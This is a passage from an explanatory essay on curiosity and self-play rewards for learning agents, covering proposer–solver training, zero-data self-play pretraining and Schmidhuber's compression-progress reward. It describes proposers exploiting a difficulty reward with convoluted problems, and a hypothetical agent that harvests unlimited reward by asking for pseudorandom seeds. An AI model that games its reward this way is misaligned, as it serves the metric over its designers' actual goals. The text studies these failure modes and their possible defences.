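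Medium difficulty is also a poor substitute for learning progress. A solver that predicts fair coin tosses will be right 50 per cent of the time, however long it trains. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that proposers learn to exploit rewards for medium difficulty in long training runs. The models were trained on 3,323 mathematical problems written for the proof checker Lean. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success, its problems became long and convoluted. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of them required a proof that one of several statements was true, and these problems did not help the solver with the original ones.

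Their remedy is a third model, the guide, which scores each invented problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved original problem. If the solver succeeds in two out of eight attempts, the problem's difficulty score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If the guide gives it 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Problems that the solver never solves get no reward, and neither do the easiest 30 per cent.

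With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters kept improving for 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would eventually solve 7 per cent more problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also solved more than a model with 671 billion parameters that had four attempts at each problem. This comparison favours the small model, because it trained on the same problems and made 6.3 million attempts in total, compared with about 13,000 for the large one. The proposer was also given the problems it was supposed to help with, so the experiment does not test exploration for unknown goals.

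*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the success rate with an estimate of how useful each problem is for training. It calculates how learning from the problem would change the solver, and rewards the proposer if this change points in the same direction as the change from learning a set of reference problems. This can distinguish a useful problem from a coin toss with the same success rate. For programming, however, the reference problems and their solutions come from outside, so the direction of learning is also set from outside.

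*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to Schmidhuber's idea. It starts with two networks that have random weights and have never been given human data. One, the generator, writes programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, receives only the programs' outputs and predicts each next byte.

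They first considered rewarding the generator for outputs that are hard to predict, but it could have earned this reward by adding random bytes. Their final reward compares the direction in which the learner's weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far with the direction in which the new output would move them. In a simplified version with two weights, suppose that recent learning has changed them by (3, 1). An output that would change them by (2, 1) earns 3·2 + 1·1 = 7 points, while one that would change them by (1, −3) earns 3·1 − 1·3 = 0. An output the learner has already mastered also earns almost nothing, because it would hardly change the weights.

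The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers within 512 rounds of training. Drawing programs at random from the same language would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. As training continued, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, music and speech that neither network had trained on, and it improved much faster than a learner trained on random programs. Given enough examples in its input, it could also do simple new tasks, such as reversing a string, almost without error.

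This is good evidence that a learner can acquire widely useful regularities without any external reward or data. However, Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA sequences to choose training settings, though not to train the networks. They also picked the reward after trying several at small scale. Training on artificial grammars gave better results on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the tests measured prediction, so they don't show that an agent would reach goals faster. A learner also can't discover facts about a particular world, such as which switch controls the light, from self-generated programs.

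### Random data with a hidden key

An agent that values compression progress for its own sake may have an easy way to earn unlimited reward. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks credits this objection to Steve Rayhawk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, raised a similar one after Schmidhuber's talk on compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

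The objection uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a small secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose that the seed has 20 bits and the output has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, bits. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It has a machine pick a seed that the agent doesn't know and generate the output.
2. It observes the output. Its compressor finds no pattern, so it needs 1,048,576 bits to record the data.
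3. The machine reveals the seed.
4. The compressor now needs only the 20 bits of the seed, plus the short generator program, which it can reuse every time.
5. The agent has saved 1,048,556 bits, apart from the generator program, and collects them as intrinsic reward. It then asks for a new seed.

In Yudkowsky's version, the machine encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. Either way, the agent learns one arbitrary number per round, which will not help with any later task. Finding out how a lamp works might save it a few hundred bits, and only once. An agent good at maximising compression progress would therefore prefer the machine to science.

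Unlike white noise, the output contains a regularity that the agent did not know and learns easily. The reward works exactly as Schmidhuber defined it, so testing the old and new compressors on the same data does not help.

One reply is to ignore running time when measuring compression. Looks points out that a compressor could then replace the seed with a short stretch from the beginning of the output and a program that tries all 1,048,576 seeds until one reproduces that stretch. This description is already about as short as the one with the seed, so learning the seed earns almost no reward.

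Looks finds that the reward also stays small if halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. Trying all the seeds takes about 21 million steps if each test takes 20 steps, while generating the output takes about a million. The difference is worth roughly four bits:

| How the agent measures compression | Bits before learning the seed | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what its limited compressor can find | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,556 |
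| By the shortest description, ignoring running time | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| By the shortest description, counting running time | about 44 | about 40 | about 4 |

But the last two rows assume a compressor that can find the shortest description, so this reply doesn't cover the limited agents that Schmidhuber designed the curiosity reward to help. A computer can quickly try every 20-bit seed, but there are too many 128-bit seeds for any computer to try. Until a real agent learned the seed, it would have to store the whole output, as in the first row.

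Looks prefers to weight compression progress by the kind of data. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, while books and images of faces would get a positive weight. This is practical and may be closer to human curiosity, but someone has to decide in advance which data matter, so the method is no longer one simple principle meant to work in any environment. The weights may also have loopholes. If images of faces have a positive weight, the agent could ask for encrypted ones, and the designer would have to decide whether these are faces or noise.

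The designer can also treat curiosity purely as a means. The agent receives intrinsic reward only while it trains or explores, and the designer judges it by how well it does on later tasks. Once the intrinsic reward is gone, the agent has no reason to ask for new seeds. The designer has to remove the reward deliberately, because every new seed is a new discovery. Herrmann and colleagues argue that intrinsic reward fades by itself, but that does not happen here. An agent with access to a computer could still waste its whole exploration phase on seeds. Under this approach, the agent also does not stay curious throughout its life, and compression progress cannot be its ultimate goal.

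The reward that Cowsik and colleagues use suggests another defence, although they did not test it against this objection. It is given for outputs that extend what the learner has been learning over a long period, and a single seed is useful for only one output. Learning how to use a seed is a reusable skill, but the agent would soon master it and get no more reward for it. However, such a reward might also undervalue a real discovery that has little in common with anything the agent has learned before.
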